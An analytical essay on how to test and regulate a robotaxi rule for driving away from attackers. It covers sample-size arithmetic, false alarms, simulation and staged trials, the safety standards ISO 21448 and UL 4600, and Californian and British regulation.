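A clean record with office workers doesn't show how the software treats wheelchair users, so each group needs its own test of at least 30,000 encounters. An audit of six separate groups would take at least 180,000.

The same arithmetic applies to existing benchmarks. In the sequences, Claude Opus 5.5 agreed to none of the harmful requests it should have refused. Cui and colleagues' percentages imply that there were only 79 such requests, so the true rate of agreement could be as high as 3.8%.

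A large fleet could collect the encounters quickly. Waymo says it gives more than half a million rides a week, according to *What California regulators want from Waymo* (Nusca, 2026). At the earlier figure of ten close encounters a ride, that makes 5 million encounters a week, or about 30,000 an hour. Collecting 30,000 encounters with a group that accounts for one in 1,000 would take six weeks.

Those encounters must involve enough different people, however. Suppose the 30,000 come from 600 people whom the cars each pass 50 times. If the detector's errors about the same person have a correlation, r, of 0.5, statisticians would divide the total by

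1 + (50 − 1) × r = 25.5.

That leaves the equivalent of about 1,200 independent encounters, enough to show only that the rate is below about 1 in 400.

A false-alarm rate of 1 in 10,000 would mean 500 false alarms a week for this fleet, or one per 1,000 rides. Staff could handle that many calls. But if the cars pushed forward at each false alarm, and one push in ten caused a serious injury, they would seriously injure about 50 harmless people a week. To show that there would be fewer than one mistaken push a year, the company would need about 780 million encounters without an error, or three years of driving. This is a strong argument against letting software alone decide to push forward.

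Misses are easier to measure in staged scenes than on the street. If the software catches the attacker in all of 30 independent hostile scenes, its miss rate is probably below 10%. On the street, somebody has to find the attacks the software missed. If one encounter in 100,000 is hostile and a reviewer spends 20 seconds on each encounter, finding one attack takes about 560 hours. Police reports and rider complaints would reveal the serious cases much faster, but a brief threat that nobody reported would not be counted.

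### Simulators, actors and recordings

Waymo already tests its whole driving system in simulation, on closed courses and on public roads. Each could test part of an escape rule.

Simulation is the only acceptable way to find out what happens when a car drives off with a child underneath. It can repeat the scene a thousand times with the child in slightly different places. Its main weakness is that simulated people do whatever the programmer assumed. If every simulated attacker steps back when the car creeps forward, pushing forward will look safe. Testers should also simulate people who hold on, fall over or become angrier, and report the results for each. They must give simulated attackers and bystanders the same range of faces and clothes, or the software could learn to associate certain faces or clothes with hostility.

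On a closed course, actors can strike a real car, with a dummy in place of anyone who might go under a wheel. This tests real sensors in darkness, in rain and with a face pressed against the glass. But actors who know that a person can cut the power may be unusually bold, as some volunteers were in Soni and Fox's crossing experiment, so a staged attack would be poor evidence of how easily a moving car scares real attackers away.

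Testers shouldn't stage a surprise attack on a passenger to see how frightened they become. Volunteers should know roughly what will happen and be able to stop it at once, and testers should take particular care with anyone who has survived an assault. They should pay disabled people to play themselves, because an actor's imitation of a tremor could teach the software the wrong movement. They shouldn't use replica guns on public streets, because a passer-by might call the police or try to intervene.

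A company can run new software on its fleet's recordings of real people and streets, and count how often it would have raised an alarm. Because no car has to be driven, replay is the cheapest way to collect the 30,000 encounters, or even some of the 780 million. Replay stops being reliable once the software chooses a different action from the one the car took. If the car waited in the recording and the new software would have reversed, nobody knows what the man would have done next.

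The people in these recordings didn't volunteer for an experiment, and some were ill or frightened. Outside auditors could watch the footage on the company's premises and take away only counts, and the company could delete clips it no longer needs. Auditors would also have to check that the company had not left out embarrassing incidents. In California they could compare the recordings with the reports the state now requires. The California Public Utilities Commission's *Decision Adopting New Data Reporting Requirements for Autonomous Vehicles* expanded those requirements. Operators must now report cars that get stuck, as well as collisions, according to the trade site Teslarati.

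### People who learn the rule

A test using actors who are unfamiliar with the software measures only how well it would work when first introduced. Robbers may later learn to approach calmly, and pranksters may learn which gesture makes the car drive away.

Testers could measure this by running the trial in rounds. In the first round, the players know nothing about the rule. Before the second, they watch recordings of how the car reacted, and before the third, they read the rule. The testers pay some players for each minute they hold the car in place and others for making it flee when nobody is in danger. If the software catches 27 of 30 attackers in the first round and 15 of 30 in the third, the company should plan for a sensitivity of 50%, not 90%.

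The results of such a trial would also show people how to fool the car. The company could publish the error rates, give the methods only to regulators and other operators, and fix the worst weaknesses first. Keeping the whole rule secret would work for a while at most, because anyone can walk up to a robotaxi and experiment, so a safe rule has to work reasonably well even after everyone knows it. Secrecy would also be unfair to harmless people, who need to know how to avoid being mistaken for hostile.

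Developers may train on the matched scenes if they are public, so an independent body should keep most of the clips private and film new ones every year.

### What the standards and benchmarks cover

Two safety standards bear on this problem, but neither tells a company how well its cars must deal with attackers.

ISO 21448, *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022), covers dangers that arise when a vehicle works as designed but the design isn't good enough, for instance because the software misinterprets a scene. It includes foreseeable misuse, as well as remote assistance where that could create a hazard. It excludes "feature abuse", meaning deliberate actions that clearly violate the system's intended use. One draft example, reproduced by GlobalSpec, a website that sells standards, is a driver who uses a fake hand to fool a steering wheel sensor.

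A stranger who traps a robotaxi is quite different from that driver, because he isn't operating the feature and the car is doing what its designers intended when it stops for him. A company could argue that the exclusion covers him, but a regulator could reply that the car's misreading of the scene is exactly what the standard is meant to address. ISO is revising the standard, but the revision may not settle the question, because the scope listed for the working draft in *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2026) keeps the same exclusion.

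The scope of UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous products, explicitly includes abuse, physical attacks and malicious acts by people such as pedestrians (UL, 2023). One of the standard's examples is a crowd that has spilled into the street at a fire, with injured people calling for robotaxis to take them to hospital. A company may choose not to operate its cars in such conditions, but it must then argue that this choice doesn't itself create an unacceptable risk. For example, a company that kept its cars out of riots would have to consider what happens if a car is already in one.

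The standard doesn't cover how to ensure that remote staff can control a vehicle safely, or the ethics of weighing one kind of harm against another. These are two of the main difficulties in deciding whether to move a car away from an attacker. UL also states that the standard sets no pass or fail criteria for safety, so a company can follow it and still choose its own acceptable false-alarm rate.

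Robot-safety benchmarks score models on set questions, but these are mostly about accidents. *Generating Robot Constitutions & Benchmarks for Semantic Safety* (2025) describes the first ASIMOV benchmark, which tests whether models controlling robots recognise undesirable actions. Jindal and colleagues based the second on hospital injury reports, including one about a child who had a pill from his grandmother's case in his mouth.

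The second benchmark's most useful idea for robotaxis is to score timing. Models watch a video and name the last moment when a robot could have prevented the injury. Gemini 2.5 Pro was off by an average of 0.75 seconds, and came within half a second in 56% of the videos. Newer models would probably do better. A similar test for robotaxis would have models name the last moment when the car had a clear way out before people surrounded it.

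### What regulators ask for

Under the Passenger Safety Plan that Waymo submitted to California in January 2026, the company first tries to avoid hostile people, such as by routing cars away from trouble. If that fails, the car can play messages including "Stop. Authorities are on their way", and riders can call for urgent help or sound the horn from a screen. In very limited circumstances, staff can reposition a car remotely at very low speed. The plan's example is moving a car onto a freeway shoulder, not away from an attacker.

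The state approved the plan on 14 August. CPUC's *Disposition of Waymo Advice Letter 0004 and 0004-A* (2026) calls it "complete relative to the requirements". That means Waymo had described everything it was required to, not that anyone had tested the measures in a staged attack. The plan mentioned the horn in January, but Barmann reports that Sherman Watson could not sound one during the attack in May. The feature may not have reached his car, or he may not have known how to use it. A staged test with ordinary riders could find either problem.

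Some newer Californian rules are much easier to check. Since 1 July 2026, operators have had to provide an emergency hotline that staff answer within 30 seconds, a two-way voice link in each car, and a way to keep cars out of emergency areas, according to GrowSF's *Kevin Mullin Proposes Federal Robotaxi Rules* (2026). Mullin, a congressman, wants similar rules nationwide, which would give cars two minutes to comply with a request to avoid an area. Inspectors can test all this with a phone and a stopwatch. But the rules were written mainly for emergency crews, and answering a trapped passenger's call quickly doesn't ensure that the passenger can get away.

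In Great Britain, the Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires safety principles that aim for self-driving vehicles to be at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. Testers could make that comparison by putting such drivers through the same matched scenes as the vehicles. Regulators would still have to decide whether a careful driver with an attacker at the window would wait or drive off.

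In July 2026, after stalled Waymo cars helped bring traffic to a standstill at San Francisco's Fourth of July fireworks, Mayor Daniel Lurie wrote to California asking for tougher standards. He wanted companies to "prove it before you deploy it". His letter covered crowds, major events and emergencies, not attackers, and KQED's *San Francisco Mayor Daniel Lurie Calls on State to Tighten Autonomous Vehicle* (2026) notes that he has little authority to set standards himself. But his principle applies even more strongly to a rule that lets a car flee attackers, because a car that wrongly flees can run somebody over, whereas one that copes badly with a crowd usually causes a traffic jam.

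A state regulator can already demand proof of safety after something goes wrong. On 11 November 2026, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo's driverless cars from freeways until the company can show that they respond safely to construction zones, emergency vehicles and other hazards. Waymo had made corrections after similar problems in May, but Nusca reports that the department found its cars still entering active construction zones. A company's assurance that it has fixed a problem is therefore weak evidence unless the old software fails a test that the new software passes.

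Regulators could ask for that evidence before an escape rule takes effect. An operator must submit a revised safety plan if a change would "materially affect" its approach to passenger safety, and letting cars or staff drive away from attackers probably would. When Waymo submitted its last plan, CPUC officials asked for more information about children riding alone. They could also ask for the results of tests with matched scenes and staged attacks.
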